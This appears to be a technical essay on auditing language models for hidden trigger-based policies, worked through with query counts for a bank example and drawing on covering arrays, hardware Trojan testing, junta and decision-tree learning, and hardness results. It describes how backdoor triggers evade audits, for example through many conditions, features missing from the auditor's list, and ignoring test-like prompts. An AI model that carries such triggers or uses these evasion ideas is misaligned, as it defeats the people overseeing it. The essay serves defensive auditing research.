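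Five of Kuhn's six studies concern faults that programmers introduced by accident, and in the sixth, researchers inserted the errors. Auditors can't learn much from these studies about someone who adds conditions to avoid detection, because a person who knows that auditors test all combinations of six conditions can use seven.

*TestifAI* (2026) notes that testers of neural networks have adopted the assumption that failures involve few conditions. Data from *M3-Test* show how this assumption can fail. Wan and Wang (2026) asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. For each question, they tried 20 changes to the image, such as different degrees of blur, 20 changes to the text, such as typing errors, and all 400 combinations. For one question, slight blur and a few misread characters each left the correct answer, "Black", unchanged, but together they changed it to "Brown".

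Wan and Wang tested two Qwen models on questions that the model got right both in their original form and with each of 40 single changes. Between 26 and 29 per cent of these questions still failed under at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the individual combined tests failed. The closest equivalent to putting every feature into one input is to test only combinations of the strongest version of each change. Of the questions that passed those 25 tests, 11 to 14 per cent failed under some other combination.

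A covering array for pairs, which also has 25 tests here, found only 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Each test has four attributes: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change. A failure that needs one particular blur level together with one particular level of misread characters depends on all four, so an array for pairs may miss it. If the auditor instead treats each of the 20 changed images and each of the 20 changed texts as a single value, the failure involves only two attributes, but covering every pair takes all 400 tests. A claim of pairwise coverage is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says how the attributes were defined. Testing in an order based on where other models had failed, also using 25 queries, found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions.

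Hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that someone adds to a chip, are closer to hidden policies because their triggers are deliberate. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos simulated a chip module for the AES encryption standard and added circuits that monitored eight of its 128 input bits. When those bits matched a secret pattern, the module switched between encryption and decryption. A covering array of 17,544 tests includes all of the roughly 366 trillion possible triggers of this kind, and it set off every eight-bit Trojan in the reported results at least 43 times. An array of 720 tests, built to cover six-bit patterns, also set off all of these Trojans. This was partly due to chance, since a random input matches a given eight-bit pattern once in 256 times, so 720 random tests should produce about three matches.

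Random suites of equal size did about as well against individual Trojans but left some patterns untested. Eleven random tests missed 1,649 of the 32,512 two-bit patterns, while the designed array of eleven missed none. For eight-bit patterns, however, the designed array has 17,544 tests, whereas about 9,700 random ones would cover all 366 trillion patterns with 99 per cent probability, by the calculation used for the bank.

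*COVERT* (2026) covers a harder case, in which several events inside a processor must occur in sequence to set off the trigger. It reports that its tests set off about 60 per cent of such triggers in the part that fetches instructions, and nearly all of those in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic. The comparable trigger for a chatbot would depend on the order of messages in a conversation, which a list of yes/no features leaves out unless the auditor adds features for order.

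Chip testers have two advantages over an auditor of a language model. In *Combinatorial Methods Enable the Detection and Location of Hardware Trojan Horses*, Simos, Kampel and Kitsos (2022) compare each output with that of a trusted implementation, so they recognise any wrong answer immediately. A longer trigger also needs more circuitry, which makes the Trojan easier to find by other means. Simos and colleagues therefore recommend covering arrays for short triggers and established hardware tests for long ones. A language model has the same number of weights whether its trigger has two literals or ten, so an auditor can't count on longer triggers being easier to find in the same way.

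### Triggers in text

A text trigger may be a conjunction of presence literals, meaning that it fires when certain words all appear in the prompt. The one-query test fails here because one prompt cannot hold every word. Suppose a model reads 100,000 different tokens (words or pieces of words) and the auditor uses prompts of 10,000 tokens. Ten prompts can together contain every token once, which is enough to test every single-token trigger.

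There are ten billion possible ordered pairs of adjacent tokens. A prompt contains 9,999 adjacent pairs, so the auditor needs about a million prompts to test them all. That number is also enough, because the auditor can write a sequence in which every pair occurs exactly once and cut it into prompts that overlap by one token. Testing every sequence of three adjacent tokens takes about 100 billion prompts.

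Covering triggers that require two tokens anywhere in the prompt takes far fewer prompts. The auditor divides the vocabulary into 20 blocks of 5,000 tokens and writes one prompt for each pair of blocks. These 190 prompts contain every possible pair of tokens. Adding a copy of each prompt with its tokens in reverse order, for 380 in total, also covers triggers that require one token to come before the other. The number of prompts grows quickly as the trigger requires more tokens, even if it doesn't require any token to be absent. Each prompt holds a tenth of the vocabulary, so it contains only about one in ten billion of the possible sets of ten tokens, and ruling out all triggers of that size takes at least ten billion prompts.

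These counts assume that the model responds to a trigger in the middle of 10,000 unrelated tokens just as it does in an ordinary message. It might instead ask what the user means, refuse, or produce nonsense in which the auditor can't recognise the hidden behaviour. The trigger then effectively has another literal, "the prompt looks like ordinary text", which no packed prompt satisfies, so even a million normal outputs from such prompts would rule out nothing. Similarly, Voyiatzis and colleagues mention hardware Trojans that stay inactive when they detect signals used for testing.

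An auditor can test whether packed prompts work by training a similar model to respond to a known phrase and checking whether packed prompts containing that phrase set it off. If they don't, shorter prompts may work, but the auditor will need more of them. With 100 tokens per prompt instead of 10,000, covering single tokens takes 1,000 prompts instead of ten, and covering adjacent pairs takes about 101 million instead of one million.

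### When the trigger uses a feature that is not on the list

Suppose the bank's auditor has not thought of the system prompt as a feature and uses the same one for every query. If that prompt doesn't name the subsidiary in the trigger, no query can set off the hidden policy, even if the auditor covers every pattern of the other 999 features.

If the system prompt varies for unrelated reasons and names the subsidiary in one query out of 100, random testing still works but needs more queries. The nine listed literals hold in one random input out of 512, so all ten hold in one out of 51,200. Finding the trigger with 99 per cent probability takes about 236,000 queries, 50 times as many as when the feature was on the list. A universal set is no longer guaranteed to find the trigger, because it may contain the right pattern of nine features only once, and that input will probably have the wrong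 system prompt.

Features missing from the auditor's list also affect identification. If the auditor finds a triggering input and reverses only the listed features, the system prompt stays the same throughout the search, so the search returns nine literals and the auditor reports a trigger that is broader than the real one. To check for this, the auditor can keep the nine values fixed and change everything else, including the wording, tone, system prompt and layout. If some of these versions produce normal outputs, at least one more condition matters, and comparing them with the original input can suggest what to add to the list.

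## Policies that depend on a few features: juntas and decision trees

A hidden policy can have branches. The bank's model might misbehave for Portuguese speakers when a payment tool is available, and for everyone else when the prompt includes a spreadsheet. No single list of literals describes this policy, although it depends on only three features.

Learning theorists have two standard classes for rules of this kind. A k-junta is any function that depends on at most k of the n features. A decision tree tests one feature, uses the result to choose the next feature to test, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The branching policy is both a 3-junta and a decision tree with four leaves that tests the language first and then either the tool or the spreadsheet.

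Suppose the auditor suspects a junta, a policy that depends on at most ten of the bank's 1,000 features. Ten features have 1,024 patterns of values, and the policy can be on or off for each, so there are about 5 × 10³³¹ possible policies instead of 2.7 × 10²⁶. Ruling them all out takes no more queries than before. If a junta misbehaves on one input, it misbehaves on every input with the same values of its relevant features, so it contains a conjunctive trigger with at most ten literals, which a universal set will activate. The same holds for a decision tree that tests at most ten features on any path, because an input reaches a given bad leaf exactly when it passes a specific series of at most ten tests. About 4,700 random queries will catch any fixed policy in either class with 99 per cent probability, and 67,000 will cover all of them at once. The larger classes require more queries only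 when the auditor wants to identify the policy.

### Identifying a junta

After a hit, at most 100 queries identify a conjunctive trigger with ten literals. A junta takes more, because the auditor has to learn a separate output for each of the 1,024 patterns. Each answer gives one bit, and it takes 1,102 bits to single out one of 5 × 10³³¹ policies. So any method needs roughly 1,100 queries or more, even if it makes random choices and sometimes fails. In general, Bshouty and Costa show that a randomised auditor needs on the order of k log n + 2^k queries. A deterministic auditor, who must complete a universal set, needs at least on the order of 2^k log n.

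To succeed with the smaller number of queries, the auditor needs adaptive choice as well as randomness. Suppose the auditor already knows nine of a trigger's ten features, but not whether each must be present or absent. The tenth feature must be present, and it could be any of the other 991. A query gives information about the tenth feature only if it has the right pattern on the other nine, which have 512 possible patterns. Picking one feature out of 991 takes about ten queries. An auditor who submits everything in one batch must make about ten queries for each of a large share of the 512 patterns, while an adaptive auditor can find the right pattern first and make the ten queries only there.

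Bshouty and Costa describe an adaptive method that goes back to Peter Damaschke. The auditor submits a universal set and records the outputs. If some are bad and others normal, the auditor picks one input of each kind, A and B. Suppose A and B differ on 500 features. At least one of those features must be relevant. The auditor then queries a mixed input that takes half of the 500 values from A and half from B. Its output must differ from that of one of the two originals, and the auditor pairs it with that original. The new pair differs on only 250 features. Repeating this halving leaves a pair that differs on a single feature after about nine queries, and that feature must be relevant.

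Suppose this search finds the language feature in the branching policy. The auditor sorts the recorded inputs into Portuguese and non-Portuguese ones. Among the Portuguese inputs, those with a payment tool gave bad outputs and those without gave normal ones, so the auditor can again choose a pair with different outputs. Both inputs are in Portuguese, so the search can't return language again, and it finds the tool. Sorting by language and tool gives four groups. The two non-Portuguese groups still contain both kinds of output, and a search in one of them finds the spreadsheet. Sorting by all three features gives eight groups, each with a single output, and these outputs make up the complete policy.

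The auditor can safely stop there. If another feature were relevant, two patterns that differ only in that feature would give different outputs. The universal set contains both patterns, so one of the groups would still be mixed.

For the bank, this method takes the 67,000 queries of the universal set plus at most 100 for the searches. If the auditor uses random queries instead, about 11,800 will include all 1,024 patterns on the ten relevant features with 99 per cent probability. Bshouty and Costa reduce the number further by filling in the table of outputs last. One pair of patterns is enough to prove that a feature is relevant, so to find all ten, the random queries have to include at most 20 particular patterns, which takes about 7,800 queries. Completing the table then takes at most 1,024 more, for a total of about 8,900 including the searches.

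Each step of a binary search has to wait for the previous answer. For an auditor with a few days of access, the number of steps can matter more than the total number of queries. To shorten the searches, Bshouty and Costa first assign the features at random to k³ groups and give all features in a group the same value. With k = 10 there are 1,000 groups, and the chance that two relevant features share a group is at most 4.5 per cent. With a million features, each search then takes ten steps instead of 20, and one extra batch of queries locates the relevant feature within each group. The grouping doesn't help with the bank, which has only 1,000 features.

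All of this assumes that the policy is a junta. Goschin's result implies that checking this exactly takes too many queries to be practical, but an approximate check takes far fewer. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) gives a test for any class of k-juntas that an auditor can learn exactly, provided that the class stays the same when the auditor renumbers features or fixes their values. The test distinguishes policies in the class from those that differ from every member on at least a share τ of all inputs. If exact learning takes Q(n) queries, the test takes Q(O(k²)) plus a number of order k log²k / log log k + 1/τ, regardless of the total number of features. However, a model with a 10-junta as one hidden policy and a 30-literal trigger as another differs from the junta on at most one input in a billion, so it would pass the test at any practical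 tolerance.

### The Fourier expansion of a policy

A decision tree of depth d tests at most d features on any path, but different paths can test different features. A tree of depth ten can contain 1,023 tests, so it may depend on hundreds of features. With nearly 1,000 choices for each test, specifying one such tree takes roughly 10,000 bits. In general, identifying a tree of depth d takes at least on the order of 2^d log n queries, even for a randomised auditor.

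In 1993, Kushilevitz and Mansour published a method for learning trees that writes the policy as a weighted sum of parities. For a set S of features, let χ_S(x) be +1 if the input x contains an even number of the features in S, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Let f(x) be 1 if the output is bad and 0 if it is normal. The Fourier expansion of f is

f(x) = Σ c_S · χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n sets of features. The coefficient c_S is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs, so it measures how closely the bad outputs follow the parity of S.

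For the trigger "French, with a tool", the expansion is

¼ − ¼χ_F − ¼χ_T + ¼χ_FT.

When a prompt has both features, χ_F and χ_T are −1 and χ_FT is +1, so the four quarters add up to 1. When it has only the French feature, they cancel to 0.

Longer conjunctions work the same way. A literal that requires feature i to be present equals (1 − χ_i)/2, and one that requires it to be absent equals (1 + χ_i)/2. Multiplying k such factors gives 2^k terms, each with a coefficient of 2^−k or −2^−k. The bank's trigger therefore has 1,024 non-zero coefficients, all of size 1/1,024. Their squares add up to 1/1,024, the share of inputs that meet the trigger. In general, the squared coefficients of any policy add up to the share of inputs with bad outputs.

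### Searching for the large coefficients

The bank has 2^1000 sets of features, far too many to estimate each coefficient separately. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Kushilevitz and Mansour's method works by estimating the sum of squares for a whole group of coefficients at once.

The auditor chooses a threshold θ and goes through the features in a fixed order. The first feature divides the sets into those that contain it and those that don't. The auditor estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group and drops any group whose sum is below θ², because no coefficient in it can be as large as θ. The auditor then splits each remaining group by the next feature, and continues until every group is a single set. The squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/θ² groups can remain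 at any stage.

In the example with French, a tool and an attachment, suppose the auditor splits by the attachment first. The four sets that contain it have coefficients of zero, so the auditor drops them. The squared coefficients of the other four sum to ¼. Splitting these sets by French gives two groups with sums of ⅛ each, and splitting those by the tool gives four single sets, each with a squared coefficient of 1/16.

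To estimate a group's sum, the auditor submits pairs of inputs. Both inputs in a pair have the same random values for the features that the search hasn't reached yet, but independent random values for the others. A pair counts as 0 unless both outputs are bad. If both are bad, it counts as the product of the two inputs' parities (+1 or −1) over the features that the group's sets must contain. The average over many pairs estimates the sum of squares. For the group with the attachment, a pair of bad outputs counts as +1 when both inputs have an attachment or neither does, and as −1 when only one does. The attachment doesn't affect the output, so the two cases are equally common and the average is zero. The procedure needs membership queries, because two random examples almost never agree on hundreds of features.

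The threshold has to be as low as 2^−k to find a conjunctive trigger with k literals. If the bank's auditor sets θ at 0.01, every group eventually falls below θ², and the search ends by guessing that the model never misbehaves. With θ at 1/1,024, the search keeps the right coefficients but needs a very large number of queries, because once it has passed all ten relevant features, both inputs in a pair meet the trigger only about once in a million pairs. A million pairs contain about 2,000 triggering inputs, and the auditor could have identified the trigger from any one of them with 100 more queries. For a single conjunction, the Fourier search is therefore much worse than random testing followed by binary search.

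Its advantage is that it also works for policies with many branches. Each bad leaf of a tree is a conjunction of at most d literals, so every coefficient of the whole tree is a multiple of 2^−d. Non-zero coefficients therefore have a size of at least 2^−d, and there are at most 4^d of them. An auditor who estimates them closely enough can recover the policy exactly by rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple of 2^−d.

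In *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019), Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon compare this approach with a later randomised method by Vitaly Feldman and two of their own. All four run in time polynomial in n and 2^d. For randomised methods, the table omits factors polynomial in d. The last column gives only the largest power of 2 for d = 10.

| Method | Type | Order of queries | Largest power of 2 for d = 10 |
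|---|---|---|---|
| Kushilevitz and Mansour | deterministic | 2^(18d+o(d)) log n | 10⁵⁴ |
| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon | deterministic | 2^(5.83d) + 2^(2d+o(d)) log n | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Feldman | randomised | 2^(2d) log n | 1 million |
| Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon | randomised | 2^(2d) + 2^d log n | 1 million |
| Lower bound | either | 2^d log n | 1,024 |

The improved randomised method combines features into groups, much as Bshouty and Costa do for juntas, and runs Feldman's method on the groups. A tree of depth ten may need about eight million groups, so grouping saves queries only when there are many more features than that. No one knows whether any method can use substantially fewer than 2^(2d) log n queries.

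A deterministic auditor needs far fewer than 3.5 × 10¹⁷ queries if computing time doesn't matter. If two trees of depth d differ on any input, they differ on every input with some particular pattern of at most 2d feature values. A universal set for 2d features therefore contains an input that separates them. For the bank, the set must cover all patterns of 20 features, and about 120 million random inputs do so with 99 per cent probability. The answers leave only one possible tree, but finding it can take 2^(O(d²)) time.

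### Small trees with deep leaves

The size of a decision tree is its number of leaves. A conjunctive trigger with k literals needs only k + 1 leaves, since the tree can test the literals one after another and give a normal output as soon as one fails. A trigger with 40 literals has a tree of only 41 leaves, but its bad leaf is at depth 40, so a random input reaches it about once in a trillion tries.

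Such a tree takes relatively few queries to approximate. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2021) proves that learning a tree with s leaves to within a tolerance τ takes on the order of s log n chosen queries and (s/τ) log s random examples. For 41 leaves and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that is about 400 chosen queries and 22,000 random examples, ignoring constant factors. The guess that the model never misbehaves would easily meet this tolerance. Learning the same tree exactly by the same paper's method takes on the order of 2^s + s log n queries, or about two trillion. The auditor can't avoid a number of this size, because just ruling out 40-literal triggers with a fixed list of queries takes at least 3.8 trillion.

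A limit on depth helps much more than a limit on size. Over the uniform distribution, two trees of depth d that behave differently disagree on at least a 2^−d share of inputs. This is because each tree equals a polynomial of degree at most d, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is non-zero on at least that share of inputs. A tree of the same depth that approximates the policy with error below 2^−d therefore matches it exactly. With limits on both size and depth, exact learning takes on the order of s(2^d log s + log n) queries. If the auditor could be sure that no leaf of the 41-leaf tree was more than six tests deep, this would be about 10,000 queries.

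Deep leaves take many queries to find partly because so many other leaves give the same normal output. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) study the case where each answer reveals which leaf the input reached. The auditor has a fixed collection of N inputs with n numerical features, such as the number of turns in a conversation, and wants to know the leaf for every input. For a tree with s leaves, this takes at most 2^(O(s)) · (n + log N) queries. For a decision list, a tree whose tests form a single chain, it takes only about s²(n + log N). A conjunctive trigger is a decision list, so the number of queries no longer doubles with each additional literal. If the answers are only "bad" or "normal", some trees with few leaves require a number of queries proportional to N.

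### Finding a short description takes computing time

An auditor may have enough answers to determine a tree but still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. The difficulty depends on the kind of description the auditor wants. Proper learning requires a guess in the same form as the target, so if the target is a tree with s leaves, the guess must be a tree with at most s leaves. Improper learning allows any accurate description, such as a list of Fourier coefficients.

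In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) settled a question open since at least 1993. They show that it is NP-hard to find an approximately correct tree of the target's size under an arbitrary distribution, even with membership queries and a constant error tolerance. The problem stays NP-hard when the learner receives the whole function at the start, written as a larger tree. The difficulty is therefore computational, and more queries would not remove it.

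Their proof starts from a network of points and lines. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard, even approximately. Koch and colleagues define a function with one feature per point, which gives 1 when the input contains exactly the two ends of some line. After they add copies of the features to magnify the difference in tree size, the smallest tree for this function is small when the network has a small vertex cover and larger when it doesn't. A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also be a fast way to estimate the smallest vertex cover.

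Earlier proofs for random examples don't work when the learner can make queries, because the function they use contains the solution to the hard problem, a vertex cover. That function outputs 1 when at least one feature from a secret list is present, so a learner can find the list by testing each feature alone. In the new proof, anyone with the network can compute the answer to every query, so the answers cannot reveal the vertex cover.

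Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) show in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the problem remains NP-hard even if the learner may return a tree that is larger than necessary by any constant factor, such as ten. They prove this by taking several independent copies of the function and combining their outputs by parity, which multiplies the gap between small and large trees with each copy.

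This hardness has little effect on many audits. Neither detection nor certification requires a description of the policy, and a single conjunctive trigger is easy to write down once the binary searches have found its literals. For a branching policy, an auditor who wants to know which customers were affected can use any description that predicts the outputs, such as a polynomial, and improper learners can produce one from queries in polynomial time. The hardness matters when the auditor wants to give a regulator the shortest possible set of rules. This may still be feasible for a small tree, because the auditor can use queries to find the relevant features and then search for a tree over those alone. In Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's 2021 version, the search takes time of order 2^s for a tree with s leaves, which is about two thousand steps for 11 leaves and two trillion for 41.

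Faster methods exist when the learner only has to be accurate on uniformly random inputs. In 2022, Guy Blanc and colleagues found a proper learner with a nearly polynomial running time, s^(O(log log s)) times a polynomial in n. But an auditor whose prompts come from someone else's logs may not want to assume they are uniformly distributed. In testable learning, the learner may reject a sample that doesn't look uniform, but must guarantee its guess if it accepts. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives a proper learner of this kind for trees, with queries and a running time of (n/τ)^(O(log(s/τ))). To detect the bank's ten-literal trigger, τ would have to be below 1/1,024, which makes log₂(s/τ) more than 13.

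The requirement can also remove most of the benefit of queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) shows that a testable learner for functions that are only close to a k-junta needs time n^(Ω(k)) even with queries. For the bank, n^k is 10³⁰. The result assumes that finding a parity of k features from noisy random examples is hard, a standard assumption in cryptography and learning theory.

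### Time bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't give a specific running time, so researchers have used stronger assumptions to derive one. The most common was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for n yes/no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three literals to hold, where a literal is a variable or its negation. ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(cn).

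OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation discovered by an internal Claude model. SETH, a stronger version of ETH, is therefore also false. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the bounds derived from ETH may still be true, but they no longer have a proof from a credible assumption.

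Most of these bounds for decision trees and juntas come from *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022). They apply to learners that must handle an arbitrary distribution, even if they have a full description of both the function and the distribution. The table compares these bounds with the later hardness results.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
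|---|---|---|
| Finding a tree of the target's size is hard, even with queries (2023) | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| Finding a tree within any constant factor of that size is hard, even with queries (2024) | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| The same for a factor of nearly polynomial size (2024) | SAT takes more than quasi-polynomial time | stands |
| Properly learning trees takes time n^(Ω̃(log log s)) (2022) | randomised ETH | no longer supported |
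| Properly learning k-juntas takes more than n^(o(k)) time (2022) | randomised ETH | no longer supported |
| Testing for depth d takes time exp(d^(Ω(1))) (2022) | randomised ETH | no longer supported |
| Properly learning trees takes time n^(Ω(log s)) (2022) | a conjecture about set cover | open, with weaker evidence |

NP ≠ RP means that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in NP, the class that includes 3-SAT. Under the set-cover conjecture, one approximation problem takes about as long as trying all small solutions. Koch and colleagues cited bounds that assume ETH as evidence for this conjecture. A 2009 bound by Alekhnovich and colleagues, for learners who see only random examples, also assumes ETH.

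The query counts are unaffected, because their proofs rely on what can be learned from the answers, with no assumption about computing time. There is also no sign yet of a practical gain for auditors. For a million variables, the new factor in the exponent, log log n / √log n, is still about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms and ignoring any hidden constant). Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same may be true of learning decision trees.

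Koch and colleagues also concluded in 2023 that even a subexponential-time algorithm for proper learning with queries was unlikely. The refutation weakens this conclusion only slightly. Their reduction turns a learner that takes time t(n) into an algorithm for SAT that takes time polynomial in t(n²), ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that takes time 2^(n^0.4) would therefore be a further breakthrough, because it would give an algorithm for SAT that takes time roughly 2^(n^0.8), which for large n is much faster than the new algorithms for 3-SAT.

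*Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (May 2026) presents a learning algorithm and argues that its running time is close to the best possible, citing the superpolynomial lower bound. That bound assumed ETH, so the argument lost this support in October. The argument already had a gap, because the paper describes the bound as a result for the uniform distribution, whereas Koch and colleagues proved it for arbitrary distributions.

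## Audits limited to realistic prompts

Many audits use only realistic prompts, such as a sample of last month's conversations or small edits of them. These prompts show what ordinary users would experience, and a model is less likely to detect that they are a test. However, the auditor no longer controls how often the trigger's conditions hold.

For the bank, limiting the audit to realistic prompts greatly increases the number of queries needed. If the auditor includes each feature with probability one half, a random input meets the trigger once in 1,024 tries on average. Suppose 25% of real conversations take place in the last quarter of the year, and 25% go past the fifth turn. Suppose also that 20% have a payment tool, 20% have a spreadsheet, 20% include a request for code, 10% have a system prompt that names the subsidiary, and 2% are in Portuguese. Nearly all meet the three absence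 literals. If these features are independent, the trigger mass is about one in a million.

Real features are rarely independent. If the subsidiary serves Portuguese speakers, the trigger mass is higher than it would be if the features were independent. If the auditor samples only conversations from March, the trigger mass is zero, because none of them takes place in the last quarter.

### What a clean sample rules out

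A PAC guarantee is of little use here because its error tolerance would have to be smaller than the probability that a prompt triggers the policy. At a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, a learner can guess that the bank's model never misbehaves and still meet the guarantee.

The number of samples needed to find the policy depends only on the trigger mass ε. The first m independent samples all miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. Adding these probabilities for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of queries up to and including the first hit, which is 1/ε. To keep the chance of a complete miss below η, it is enough to make

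m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

queries, because (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm). For ε = 0.001, Srivastava gives an expected 1,000 queries to the first hit, 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance of detection and 4,606 for 99 per cent. (Without the approximation, the last two are 2,995 and 4,603.) The average can mislead an auditor who is planning a budget, since 37 per cent of auditors who stop after 1,000 queries will have seen nothing. At the bank's one in a million, 99 per cent detection takes about 4.6 million realistic prompts, compared with 4,700 artificial ones.

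After 3,000 normal outputs, the same formula lets the auditor say with 95 per cent confidence that the trigger mass is below 0.1 per cent. If the bank handles a million conversations a month, up to 1,000 of them could still trigger the policy. The bound holds only for the distribution that the sample came from.

### Estimating the harm in deployment

Srivastava also asks how accurately an auditor can estimate the expected loss in deployment. Let ε be the trigger mass in the tests and ε′ the trigger mass in deployment, and let L be the difference in average loss between triggering inputs and all others. For any estimate based on m random test prompts, there is a model on which the expected error is at least

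(ε′L/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a safe model with one that has a hidden policy. Their true losses differ by at least ε′L. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no test prompt meets the trigger, so both models produce the same outputs and the auditor gives both the same estimate. That estimate can't be close to both true values, and its errors on the two models add up to at least ε′L. (This direct argument gives a bound twice as large. Srivastava loses a factor of two by first turning the estimate into a guess about which model the auditor has.)

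In the earlier example, the bank's trigger was met by one test prompt in a million, but by one in five prompts at a particular branch. With 100,000 test prompts, the bound on the error is about 0.045, almost a quarter of the branch's true expected loss of 0.2.

Srivastava's second bound covers an adaptive auditor, who may submit any input and choose each one after seeing the earlier outputs. Here the expected error is at least

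(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof uses a random polynomial with m coefficients to decide which inputs are triggers, so that each input is one with probability ε. A random straight line has two coefficients, and knowing one point on it doesn't help predict its height anywhere else. Likewise, the answers to m − 1 queries don't help the auditor predict whether the next input is a trigger. Each of m different queries therefore hits a trigger with probability ε, however the auditor chooses them, and the probability that at least one does is at most mε. If they all miss, the auditor can't tell the model from a safe one. Yao's principle then turns this average over random triggers into a bound for the worst-case trigger.

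This bound is much weaker than the passive bound because it contains ε where the passive bound has ε′. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 125 queries, it is only about 0.0002. An auditor who made no queries and reported that the model was safe would be off by 0.001 on average.

The random polynomial makes every input a trigger with the same probability ε, in tests and in deployment, so the average trigger mass in deployment is also ε. Srivastava notes that this construction therefore can't make triggers rare in tests and common in deployment. That would require someone in deployment to have privileged information, which a cryptographic trapdoor provides in a separate theorem.

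An ordinary secret is enough to create the gap between user and auditor, although Srivastava concludes that the gap is a matter of computing power. A user who knows the exact 30-feature setting from the earlier example can trigger the policy every time, while an auditor with a million queries will almost certainly miss it, even with unlimited computing power.

Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive auditors can do better than random samplers against particular kinds of trigger. For conjunctive triggers, choosing the inputs reduces the bank's 4.6 million queries to 4,700. The gain comes from changing the input distribution, so the auditor doesn't need to react to earlier outputs.

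### Working out the rule from random examples

If the sample contains some bad outputs, the auditor can try to infer the rule behind them. A conjunctive trigger is still easy to identify from random examples alone, because the auditor can look for the feature values that all the triggering inputs share. Identifying a junta from random examples can take far more computing time, even when the examples contain enough information to determine it.

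The standard version of this problem assumes that each feature is present in half of the examples, independently of the others. An auditor who looks at only a few features at a time can fail to find the policy. For example, if the policy is a parity that produces bad outputs when an odd number of ten secret features are present, then outputs are bad half the time for any fixed values of nine of those features. Trying every set of k features out of n takes time of order n^k.

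*Learning Juntas* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2003) gave the first method that reduces the exponent of this running time by a constant factor. It looks for one relevant feature at a time, because the auditor can then split the examples by that feature's value and search again within each group. Each round uses two searches.

The first search estimates the Fourier coefficients of all sets of up to t features, which takes about n^t time. A non-zero coefficient for a non-empty set shows that every feature in the set is relevant. The coefficients for single features are enough to reveal a conjunctive trigger. For a parity of k features, all the coefficients the search estimates for non-empty sets are zero unless t is at least k.

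The second search represents the policy as a polynomial in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. If the polynomial has degree d, it is a sum of products of at most d features each. There are about n^d possible products, and each example gives one linear equation in their 0-or-1 coefficients. Solving these equations takes time n^(ωd), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication (multiplying two N × N matrices takes about N^ω steps). A parity has degree 1, so this search finds it quickly.

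Mossel and colleagues prove that one of the two searches always succeeds. If t is more than 2k/3 and all coefficients for sets of 1 to t − 1 features are zero, the degree is at most k − t (or 1, if the policy is a parity). The two searches take equally long when t = ω(k − t), which gives a total time of about n^(ωk/(ω+1)).

### Sparse parity with noise

The second search fails if some of the answers are wrong. To find a parity, the bank's auditor has to solve equations in 1,000 unknowns. If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, the probability that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Finding a parity of k features from such examples is called the sparse parity with noise problem.

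With 10 per cent errors, 300 examples are usually enough to identify a ten-feature parity, but finding it by exhaustive search means checking 2.6 × 10²³ sets of features. The true parity agrees with about 270 of the 300 answers. The chance that the parity of at least one other set of ten features agrees with 240 or more is at most about 2 per cent.

Learning noisy parities matters even to an auditor who doesn't suspect that the policy is a parity, because learning any k-junta reduces to it. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues proved this reduction, as *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) explains. Every junta that isn't constant has a non-zero Fourier coefficient, so its outputs follow some parity at least slightly more often than chance, and the rest of the policy resembles noise to an algorithm looking for that parity.

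Gregory Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* gives a faster way to search for the parity. The secret set can be split into two halves of k/2 features each. For each possible half, the auditor lists its parity on every example, then makes a second list by multiplying those parities by the model's outputs (with both written as +1 or −1). This gives about N = n^(k/2) lists of each kind. Nearly all pairs of lists are unrelated, but the list for one half of the secret set agrees unusually often with the multiplied list for the other half. Finding such a pair is called the light bulb problem, after a puzzle about finding two bulbs in a large collection whose flickering is correlated.

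Comparing all pairs takes N² steps, which is again n^k. A faster method randomly combines the lists into N^(2/3) bundles of N^(1/3) lists, adds up each bundle and compares the sums. A bundle pair that contains the correlated lists stands out, so the auditor only needs to search within it. Matrix multiplication does all the comparisons at once, in about N^(2ω/3) steps, which equals n^(ωk/3). *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) gives a simpler algorithm that matches the best known time. According to *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem* (2023), the fastest known methods for juntas, with or without noise, all relied on solving this problem.

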